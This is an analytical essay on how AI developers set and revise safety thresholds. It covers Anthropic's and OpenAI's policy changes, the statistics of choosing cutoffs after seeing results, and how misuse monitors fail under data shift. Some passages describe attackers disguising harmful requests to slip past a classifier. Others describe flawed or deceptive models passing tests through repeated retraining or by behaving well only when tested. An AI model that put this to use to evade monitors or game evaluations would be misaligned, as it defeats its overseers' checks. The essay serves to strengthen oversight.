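Blind testing needs many similar decisions, known answers and enough ordinary work to hide the tests in. A running classifier or monitor has all three. The hypothetical biology evaluation has one model, one verdict and a launch in two weeks. The team applies its 60% cutoff only once, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with, and the team would immediately notice a second model slipped into the queue.

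A deeper problem is that nobody has established which score on the biology evaluation amounts to substantial help. Testers therefore cannot prepare a model known to be above or below the capability threshold and check that the evaluators reach the right verdict. With a seeded request, testers know the right answer because specialists agreed beforehand that the request was harmful.

Testers can still check parts of the process, for example by mixing an older model's answers into the graders' pile. They could also send that model through the whole evaluation under a code name to see whether the team reproduces its earlier score. But if each run takes two weeks, 69 runs would take more than two and a half years.

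## The case for keeping thresholds open to revision

Preregistration, masking and blind testing all protect a rule from the people who apply it. That helps only if the rule is sound, and the 60% cutoff in the hypothetical biology evaluation is a guess. People who want thresholds to stay open to revision would rather a developer publicly revise such a cutoff as it learns more than commit to it for years.

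### How a fixed rule goes wrong

A cutoff set years in advance can err in both directions. It might block a model that scores 70% because it was trained on many laboratory manuals, even though the model would give a novice little practical help at the bench. It might also pass a model that scores 55% on troubleshooting but is very good at planning around the difficult steps, a skill the test designers didn't think to measure. A developer that keeps the cutoff for consistency would make the wrong decision in both cases.

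Tests also saturate, meaning that new models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". A model may stay in this zone for as long as it is on the market, and a yes-or-no threshold would give no clear answer during that time.

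Anthropic began moving away from fixed tests in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 2.0 of the policy replaced evaluations specified in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic made the change because predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and another that required a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic concluded that the science could not support so precise a figure for the buffer.

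Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy gives two small examples of a rule hindering better testing. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with tests it considered stronger, although on one reading the policy required a formal amendment first. Anthropic listed both as lapses but believed they had led to better evaluations. The delay is trivial, but replacing tests is less reassuring because a new test can change the verdict.

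Attackers also adapt to classifiers. Suppose they discover that the hypothetical cyber classifier scores harmful requests at about 0.6 if they look like security audits. At a flag threshold of 0.70, the detection rate might fall from 81% to 60% within a month. A developer that kept the threshold at 0.70 would miss more harmful requests than before. Lowering it to 0.50 would catch many of the disguised requests but quadruple the false positive rate, and most of the people blocked would be engineers doing legitimate work. If the developer retrained the classifier instead, the scores would change and the old threshold would mean little.

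In 2024, Anthropic planned to retrain its classifiers regularly, respond rapidly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and adjust safeguards for vetted users with a legitimate need. Under version 3.4, the company expects its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse to keep meeting its standard, but offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers".

Advocates of preregistration can accept most of this argument about flag thresholds. The cyber classifier's developer can keep the promised rates fixed and move the flag threshold to meet them. Capability thresholds are harder to handle this way, because the promise is made in words and the evaluation cutoff is often the only number attached to it.

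### Why Anthropic dropped its if-then commitments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would have matching safeguards in place or would stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

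Anthropic credits the old approach with some successes. It led the company to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds proved ambiguous, American politics moved away from regulation, and no single company could meet the requirements at the higher levels. For example, the research institute RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

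Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, and it admits that it could instead have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Any developer with undefined terms in its policy could technically keep its commitments by deciding late what those terms mean.

The company's main justification is competition. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument against pausing unilaterally would apply even if evaluations were perfect.

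GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports as another justification that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Similarly, in the biology evaluation, everyone involved has much more reason to look for leaked questions if a score of 61% stops the launch than if it only obliges the developer to publish its reasoning. Preregistration and masking reduce the opportunity to tune a threshold, and softer consequences reduce the motive, but with softer consequences, crossing the threshold no longer stops the launch.

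One later event is consistent with this argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But this was a single declaration, made when less depended on it, so it cannot show what the company would have done under the old rule.

The table summarises the main changes, as GovAI describes them.

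| Question | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What if a model reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards? | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses an escape clause | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk and may proceed |
| How far ahead does the policy specify safeguards? | Two levels beyond current abilities | One level |
| How do rivals affect the safeguards? | Anthropic starts high and may go lower if rivals do not match it | Anthropic starts lower and goes higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
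| What status do new safety goals have? | Requirements | Public goals that are not "hard commitments" |

Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections, and it kept a conditional form of the pause. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But rivals do not publish what they are training, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know whether the condition applies.

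The company must produce a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes what the models can do, which threats the company considers, what safeguards are in place, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. The company can also arrange reviews when they aren't required, and has done so.

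In February 2026, Anthropic set a public goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October. The page preserves the original wording, the target date and the company's "moderate confidence" of success, so outsiders can see that nobody quietly rewrote the goal. But Anthropic also judged the result itself, using the loose criterion of whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty hunters'.

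### What versions 3.1 to 3.4 changed

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. None of the revisions restored the old commitment, although version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

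In July, Version 3.4 began requiring Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it also allowed the company to limit the fully unredacted version to 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance would have received it. Employees who receive the unredacted version are an important check, since they can compare the two versions and object if the public one is misleading.

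The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to settle a definition. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged the two in version 3.0, clarified the result in version 3.1 and changed it again in version 3.4. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing because other sources of progress are diminishing. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace suggests that the existing trend may simply continue.

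Anthropic published a coherent reason for the change, which also makes the threshold harder to cross. Readers of the changelog can assess the argument, but they cannot tell whether anyone at Anthropic had particular results in mind when making it.

### OpenAI's living document

OpenAI has also kept its rules open to change, calling its framework a "living document" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It has practical grounds for this, noting that it first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the abilities that the thresholds describe. The April 2025 update reduced the risk levels to two, High and Critical, and moved persuasion from the framework to other policies.

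The same update added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

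Outsiders could easily verify the public acknowledgement, but the other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement. The condition about overall risk is especially easy to satisfy. Once a rival's poorly guarded model is available, anyone who wants dangerous help can use it, so a second lightly guarded model will seem to add little risk. If every developer with such a clause reasoned this way, the industry's safeguards would settle just above those of its least careful developer.

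Anthropic's earlier escape clause became broader. According to GovAI, the original allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the company could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

A flexible framework can also leave the hardest question unanswered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI was tightening its safety practices at the time, so the rewrite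 need not have been self-serving, but people who write a rule at that stage know which model it will apply to first.

In September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI expects its guidelines to evolve. Both companies are relying more on arguments than on cutoffs. An argument can take account of evidence that a single score leaves out, but writing one requires many more judgements, and knowing the result can influence each of them.

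### Three options for a promise that nobody expects to keep

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment, honour it and fall behind its rivals. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause when the time came, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer more transparency in return. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow in practice.

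Their support is limited because they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, but a report that admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment will not provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to loosen their own commitments without publishing anything comparable.

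Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But instead of dropping such a commitment, a company could narrow it to something it can keep. Williams and Freund suggest examples, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. A company can bind itself to rules like these without predicting what a biology test will measure in three years.

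### The objection that a self-amended rule binds no one

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the fullest criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy, and he does not think it should pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that people relied on the promise when they decided whether to support the company. He argues that their anger was the only penalty for breaking it, so if Anthropic treats that anger as a reason to avoid firm commitments, it removes the only thing that made them firm. He wants the company to describe its plans as intentions.

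Zvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalling that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants the company held accountable. He adds that a company cannot find out which firm commitments work best by trying different ones, because a commitment it is only trying out is not firm. Zvi also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, who argues that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable.

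Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports and roadmaps, but feared a "frog-boiling" effect in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Under an if-then rule, a developer has to either stop or openly break the rule once the condition is met. A developer that publishes a series of reports might instead rate the risk as very low, then low, then moderate, with a plausible explanation for each step, and never have to decide whether to stop.

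The objection is also that outsiders cannot tell whether a company's reasons for revising a threshold are sincere. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its threshold for automated research had become hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic's published reasons may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to escape the threshold could have published the same ones.

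### The defenders' replies

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Zvi, responds to the point about timing. He writes that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that many had seen similar drafts at least three months before its release. If so, the plan predated the difficulty with that model. Outsiders cannot verify this because Anthropic published no dated drafts at the time.

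Thomas also argues that precise if-then rules were a worthwhile experiment with a negative result. He says that sensible thresholds proved extremely hard to specify years in advance, and that it was better to learn this from a voluntary policy than from a law that had locked in a bad rule. He thinks outsiders can now hold the company to account by challenging the reasoning in its reports. He concedes that the original text and many employees, including himself, made the commitments sound much more binding than they were, and that this deserves criticism.

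Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the new commitments still carry some weight because they bring more verifiable transparency and involve third parties. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denies that the change was a U-turn and says Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead.

Events since then support parts of both positions. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the first report had overlooked the platforms contractors use to give feedback on models. Few companies correct a published safety rating when the correction makes them look worse. Zvi wrote on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that he had been wrong to be sceptical of Risk Reports,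 because Anthropic was disclosing alarming information it could have withheld.

Outside reviewers have found faults in Anthropic's reasoning, as Thomas hoped they would. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected to Anthropic's use of a survey in the February report, and to an argument that neglected how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. A pass or fail against a cutoff would have given METR much less to examine. But METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, but readers cannot fully check how it reached those conclusions.

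Zvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A developer can evidently pause without having promised to. It is not yet clear whether this pause will meet Zvi's condition, and a voluntary pause is easier to end than one required by a published rule.

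Rigid rules limit the damage when a company's leaders are looking for an excuse to loosen them, but sincere leaders may need to revise rules they wrote before they understood the problem. Anthropic's critics doubt that anyone's good intentions will survive enough commercial pressure, so they would accept some bad decisions from a rigid rule. Its defenders think the rules were bad enough, and the science immature enough, that rigidity would have done more harm than good.

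### Changes that are dated, explained and visible

Both sides accept that a developer should not change its rules quietly. Zvi considers an open break with a commitment more honest than a silent edit just before a release. OpenAI's clause on competitors requires a public acknowledgement. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. The company's website lists past versions by date, with marked-up comparisons for several, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

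These arrangements still have gaps. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, so it could loosen a rule and release a model under the new rule the same day. It also provides marked-up comparisons for the minor revisions of spring 2026, but only a summary and an explanation for version 3.0, the largest change.

If the biology team adopted its colleague's proposal to raise the cutoff to 65%, a proper record would include the date of the change, both cutoffs, the reason, who approved it, and whether that person already knew the model's score.

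## How far choosing a threshold after the results distorts the verdict

Fixing rules in advance, masking graders and seeding live systems all take time, so it matters how wrong a verdict can be without them. Probability theory gives the exact error for simple cases, and medical researchers have measured it with data from real patients. The error ranges from negligible to large enough to reverse a verdict, depending mainly on how few items the developer used to set the threshold and how many alternatives the developer could choose from.

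### A threshold set at the lowest harmful score

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical cyber classifier has only 20 requests that specialists judged harmful. The lowest score among them is 0.58, so the developer sets the flag threshold there. The classifier now flags all 20, and the developer reports 100% detection.

The developer should expect to detect 20/21, or about 95%, of new harmful requests from the same source. When one new request is added to the original 20, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below the others and going undetected.

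Any particular threshold may do better or worse than that. Exactly 90% of all harmful requests score above some value. The true detection rate is below 90% only if the developer's threshold is above that value, which requires all 20 requests to have scored above it. Each does so with probability 0.9, so the chance that the true rate is below 90% is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. A developer that sets its threshold this way needs 29 harmful requests to be 95% sure that the true rate is at least 90%, and 299 to be equally sure that it is at least 99%.

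The developer would have reported 100% however bad the classifier was, which is a more serious problem than the expected gap of five points. Even a classifier that assigned scores at random would flag all 20 requests if the threshold were set at the lowest of their scores. It would also flag about 95% of harmless requests, so readers can't conclude anything without the false positive rate at the same threshold. If the developer had fixed the threshold at 0.58 in advance, catching all 20 would have been evidence of a high detection rate, because a classifier with a true detection rate of 70% would do so less than once in 1,000 tests.

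The calculation assumes that the 20 requests are independent. If they are variations on four basic attacks, they may provide little more information than four independent requests, and the expected detection rate for a new kind of attack is closer to 4/5, or 80%.

### A threshold set by counting false positives

Harmless requests are plentiful, so developers often use them to set the threshold. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 harmless requests and puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so the classifier flags 10 of them, or 1%. A new harmless request is equally likely to take any of 1,001 places in the ranking, and the classifier will flag it if it takes one of the top 10. The expected false positive rate is therefore 10/1,001, almost exactly the 1% the developer observed.

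The developer's estimate is therefore nearly right on average, but its sample of a thousand requests may be unusual. The true rate follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion, with parameters 10 and 991. If a new request is ranked by score among the thousand, the classifier would flag it in 10 of the possible positions and not in the other 991. In 95% of cases the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%, which is 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

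| Harmless items used | Items flagged | Expected true rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A threshold fixed in advance that happened to flag 10 of 1,000 items would leave nearly the same uncertainty, about 0.5% to 1.8%. Using the data to set this threshold therefore barely distorts the result, because the developer follows a mechanical rule and has many items. The developer has to fix the rule in advance (flag 1% of this calibration set) but can then calculate the threshold from the data.

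### The most favourable of several evaluations

Evaluators have more choices to make in a dangerous capability evaluation. Suppose a model is dangerous, and any one way of running the evaluation has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. In the hypothetical biology evaluation, the selection of questions alone could produce an error rate that high. A model that would correctly answer 62.5% of all the questions the specialists could have written is above the 60% cutoff, but it will score below 60% on about one in five random sets of 200 questions.

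If the evaluators run five independent versions of the evaluation and report the most favourable result, they stop the model only if all five versions catch it. If each version has an 80% chance of catching it, the chance that all five do is 0.8 to the power 5, or 33%. The evaluators therefore wrongly clear the model 67% of the time, even if each version is run honestly. If the model's true score is 62.5%, the lowest score from five fresh sets of 200 questions will be about four points lower on average, or 58.5%.

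Versions of an evaluation are rarely independent in practice. If the evaluators try five styles of prompt on the same 200 questions, and those questions are unusually hard for this model, all five scores will be too low. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that all the versions share a single outcome with probability c and are otherwise independent. The correlation between any two versions is then also c, and the chance of wrongly clearing the model with five versions is 0.2 × c + 0.67 × (1 − c).

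| Versions tried | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 23% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 29% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 34% |

With perfect correlation, the figure stays at 20%, because the extra versions give the evaluators nothing to choose between. Other patterns of overlap would give somewhat different numbers for the same correlation.

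There is some evidence that safety tools fail together. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were blunt but answered when the wording was softer. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, both missed 163 requests, compared with a prediction of 149. This overlap makes a second monitor less useful for catching what the first one misses, but it also slightly eases the worry that evaluators picked the best of several results.

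Evaluators can also choose cautiously, by acting on the most alarming of five results. They then wrongly clear a dangerous model only when all five versions clear it, which happens 0.03% of the time if the versions are independent and 10% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. Good elicitation works this way, since it looks for the highest score that any reasonable method can produce. The cautious choice also makes more harmless models fail.

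The damage can exceed the 67% figure, which only describes people who wait for a lucky result among finished versions. A team can also drop questions or regrade borderline answers until the score falls below 60%, without relying on luck.

### Cutoffs fitted to patients

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because many diagnostic tests produce a score that needs a cutoff. Studies often use the same patients to choose the best cutoff and to measure its accuracy. Leeflang and colleagues (2008) simulated such studies for a test that detects 84% of ill people and clears 84% of healthy ones. Both reported rates were about 90% in studies of 40 people and about 86% in studies of 200. For a given sample size, the distribution of test results made little difference to the overestimate.

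Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the error using data from real patients. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire and treated the 44,503 participants as the whole population. About 10% had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. The best cutoff for this population was a score of 8, which detected 80.4% of the people with depression and correctly cleared 82.0% of the others. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and, in every sample, chose the cutoff with the highest sum of these two rates.

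| People in the sample | Depressed people, roughly | Detection rate overstated by | Sum of both rates overstated by | Error in detection rate with the cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points | 7.0 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 500 | 50 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.8 points | 1.2 points | −0.1 points |

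The sum of both rates is the better measure of the distortion. A sample that leads to a cutoff of 6 will show a detection rate above 80.4% partly because a lower cutoff does detect more people, though it also produces more false positives. Adding the two rates mostly cancels this trade-off. The sum still slightly understates the error, because it compares each sample's result with the best cutoff in the population, and a cutoff of 6 performs worse than that in the population.

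An earlier study that Levis and colleagues describe used 13,255 participants and a postnatal depression questionnaire. It found nearly the same pattern, with detection overstated by 7 points in samples of 100 and by 1 point in samples of 1,000.

The distortion was mostly in the detection rate because so few participants were depressed. The data for a misuse classifier has the same imbalance, so its developer should look at the number of harmful items. If the medical results carry over, choosing a threshold on 20 harmful requests would overstate the detection rate by about five percentage points, and choosing it on 100 would overstate the rate by about two. The hypothetical classifier's detection rate fell by four points, from 81% on its calibration set to 77% on its holdout set. With 100 harmful requests in each set, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 11 points, so nobody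 could tell how much of the fall came from choosing the threshold on the calibration set.

The chosen cutoffs varied even more than the accuracy figures. They ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people, and only 17% of those samples led to the correct cutoff of 8. In samples of 1,000, the range was still 5 to 11.

Researchers often mistake this variation for a real difference between groups of patients. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression per study. In 76% of the studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended their own cutoff for their population. Levis and colleagues produced equally varied cutoffs by sampling repeatedly from a single population. An AI developer that refits its threshold for each new model on a few dozen harmful items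 will see the threshold move in the same way, and could easily find a plausible reason for each move.

These studies measure the error from picking a cutoff by an impartial rule. Someone who wants a particular verdict could produce a larger error with the same data. When Levis and colleagues kept the cutoff at 8, the average error was under one point at every sample size, so in this setting a prespecified cutoff removed nearly all of the bias.

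### Calibrating a cyber misuse monitor

Researchers who build AI monitors can avoid most of this error by using a holdout set, as Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did in a November study reported in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes a conversation and gives a cyber misuse score at each word or part of a word. They call their calibration set the validation set and their holdout set the test set.

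The validation set contained 3,846 harmless conversations. The stricter of two settings allowed the monitor to flag at most 1% of them, and it flagged 38. By the formula above, the true rate should be between about 0.7% and 1.3%, though the range should be somewhat wider because some of the conversations were related. At this setting, the monitor flagged 0.98% of the harmless test conversations. At the looser setting, which had a target of 5%, it flagged 5.44% of them, which is within the margin of error, and detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set.

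Alfano and colleagues searched 648 monitor configurations across six designs. They chose among them on the validation set, so the search did not inflate the test figures.

They then applied the same fixed threshold to harmless data from other sources, and the results varied widely.

| Harmless conversations | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| Coding sessions with real users, from an outside dataset | 0.56% |
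| Test conversations generated by the team's own attack software | 2.48% |
| Test conversations from deployment | 6.93% |
| Test conversations from the vendor Handshake | 9.64% |
| Test conversations from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.30% |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost nine points. Even without it, the highest rate is 17 times the lowest at the same threshold. The overall figure of 5.44% is close to the target because the test set has roughly the same mix of sources as the validation set.

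### When the data change

Those sources differ because a threshold produces its intended false positive rate only on data that resemble the calibration set. This error is unrelated to choosing a threshold after the results. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls a threshold's ability to keep its intended rate on other harmless data "calibration transfer", and warns that the tidy datasets researchers use can differ substantially from real users' conversations.

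The error can be large even between two collections of real conversations. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from the WildChat dataset. With that many prompts, sampling error would normally put the true rate between 0.8% and 1.2%. On harmless prompts from a second dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. English made up 79% of the LMSYS prompts, compared with 46% of the WildChat prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts had personal information replaced with markers. Karne did not test whether either difference caused the higher rates.

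To flag only 1% of the second dataset, Karne had to raise the thresholds so far that they flagged just 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. One monitor, Qwen3Guard, let through 245 of the 344 softly worded harmful requests at its WildChat threshold and 330 at the new one. Both thresholds fit the description "1% false positives", so a developer that preregistered this target without naming the calibration set could still choose between them after seeing the results.

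Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't correct for calibration data that differ from the data the monitor will process in deployment. A larger calibration set from the same source doesn't help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong false positive rate. The developer needs harmless data from the setting where the monitor will run.

Smaller studies have found more extreme failures. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a new threshold for a text-similarity guardrail. The threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models, but it also reduced detections for one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. On 192 new harmless replies from each, it flagged 7.8% for that model and 35.9% for the other. Chance alone would rarely have produced a rate above about 1.5%. The researchers had changed both the wording of the requests and the format of the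 source material, so they could not say which change caused the increase.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared several methods with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar harmless data. A standard safety classifier flagged no harmless conversations in Swahili, while a version that also looked for unusual internal activity flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined normal activity reduced that rate to 7.6%.

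A monitor can also miss more dangerous cases when conditions change. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that uses a model's internal activity at each checkpoint to predict whether further training on narrow data has made the model broadly harmful. They calibrated it on a method that trains only a small add-on to the model, and it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints on training datasets it had not seen before. When they trained the whole model instead, it missed about 22% at the same threshold, although it still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar pattern for monitors whose underlying model changes, in which the ranking is preserved but the rate at the original threshold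 drifts from its target.

A developer that never changes its threshold can therefore end up with a false positive rate or a detection rate that nobody chose. It may have good reason to recalibrate, but it could also claim that the data have changed as an excuse to replace a threshold it dislikes. Measuring the old threshold's false positive rate on fresh harmless data helps to distinguish these cases. If the threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless items and now flags 3%, the data have almost certainly changed. A rise to 1.1% is too small to justify recalibrating on those grounds.

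### Training until the tests pass

A developer can also leave the test and its cutoff unchanged and adjust the model. It tests a checkpoint, changes the training if the result is bad, and repeats this until a checkpoint passes, then releases that one. Critics argue that this is another form of the same selection, because the developer is fitting the model to the test. Any checkpoint released this way will have passed, so the pass is weaker evidence than it looks.

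An invented example shows how much repeated testing can weaken a pass as evidence that a model is sound. Suppose that half of all training runs give the model a lasting flaw, such as a tendency to deceive its users. Sound models always pass the tests, and flawed ones pass 20% of the time. If developers test each of 100 models once, 50 sound models and 10 flawed ones pass, so about 17% of the models that pass are flawed. Now suppose that developers keep adjusting and retesting the flawed models that fail, and that each adjustment leaves the flaw in place but gives the model a new 20% chance of passing. After up to five attempts each, about 34 of the 50 flawed models have passed, and about 40% of all the models that pass are flawed. With no limit on attempts, all 50 eventually pass, and half of the released models are flawed, the same share as without any testing.

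The result depends on what retraining does between tests. If each round instead gave the model a new 50% chance of being sound, only 17% of the models that passed would be flawed, however many rounds it took. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when retraining changes the model's behaviour on the test but leaves the flaw in place. That can happen if the developer trains on examples much like the test, since the model may learn to behave well only in those situations. A model that can recognise tests could also pass by behaving well only during them.

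Developers can reasonably argue that they should fix a known problem even if doing so compromises a test. If a model helps with harmful requests, they should train it to refuse and then check that it does. They can also keep inventing new tests, which makes the model less likely to pass by memorising good behaviour. But they still stop when their testers can no longer find a problem, so the released model may be the first whose problems the testers could not find.

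Test results from earlier checkpoints are also evidence about the final model. A model with a lasting flaw would probably have shown it in some test during training. A clean final result is much more convincing if no earlier checkpoint showed any sign of deception than if nine checkpoints failed and the tenth passed. Readers can use this evidence only if the developer publishes the results for every checkpoint it tested. The developer can also keep some tests out of the training process entirely, as a holdout set.

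The number of checkpoints matters even when the test is very accurate. Nghiem and colleagues examined 13 checkpoints in each training run. If all 13 were dangerous and the monitor had an independent 1.8% chance of missing each one, there would be a 21% chance that at least one looked safe. The real chance would be lower because neighbouring checkpoints are very similar. Even so, a developer that released whichever checkpoint looked safest could not quote 1.8% as its risk of error.

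In a dangerous capability evaluation, choosing a lower-scoring checkpoint may be a real safety measure. Suppose two checkpoints of the hypothetical biology model score 61% and 58%, and the developer releases the second. If the second is less capable, the public is safer. If the two are equally capable and the difference is luck, the developer has only chosen the more favourable of two measurements. The developer could check by testing the second checkpoint on questions that neither has answered, where a score that was low by luck will tend to rise.

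## Whether AI developers have changed thresholds after seeing results

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened, reinterpreted or filled in rules around the time of decisions that depended on them. Public evidence does not show that either company did so to get the result it wanted. Timing alone cannot settle the question, because a company may amend a rule shortly before applying it either because it has learned something important or because it has found that it cannot meet the rule. Better evidence includes how the wording changed, what the developer knew when it made the change, and whether the change altered a verdict.

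### The insider exclusion in Anthropic's security standard

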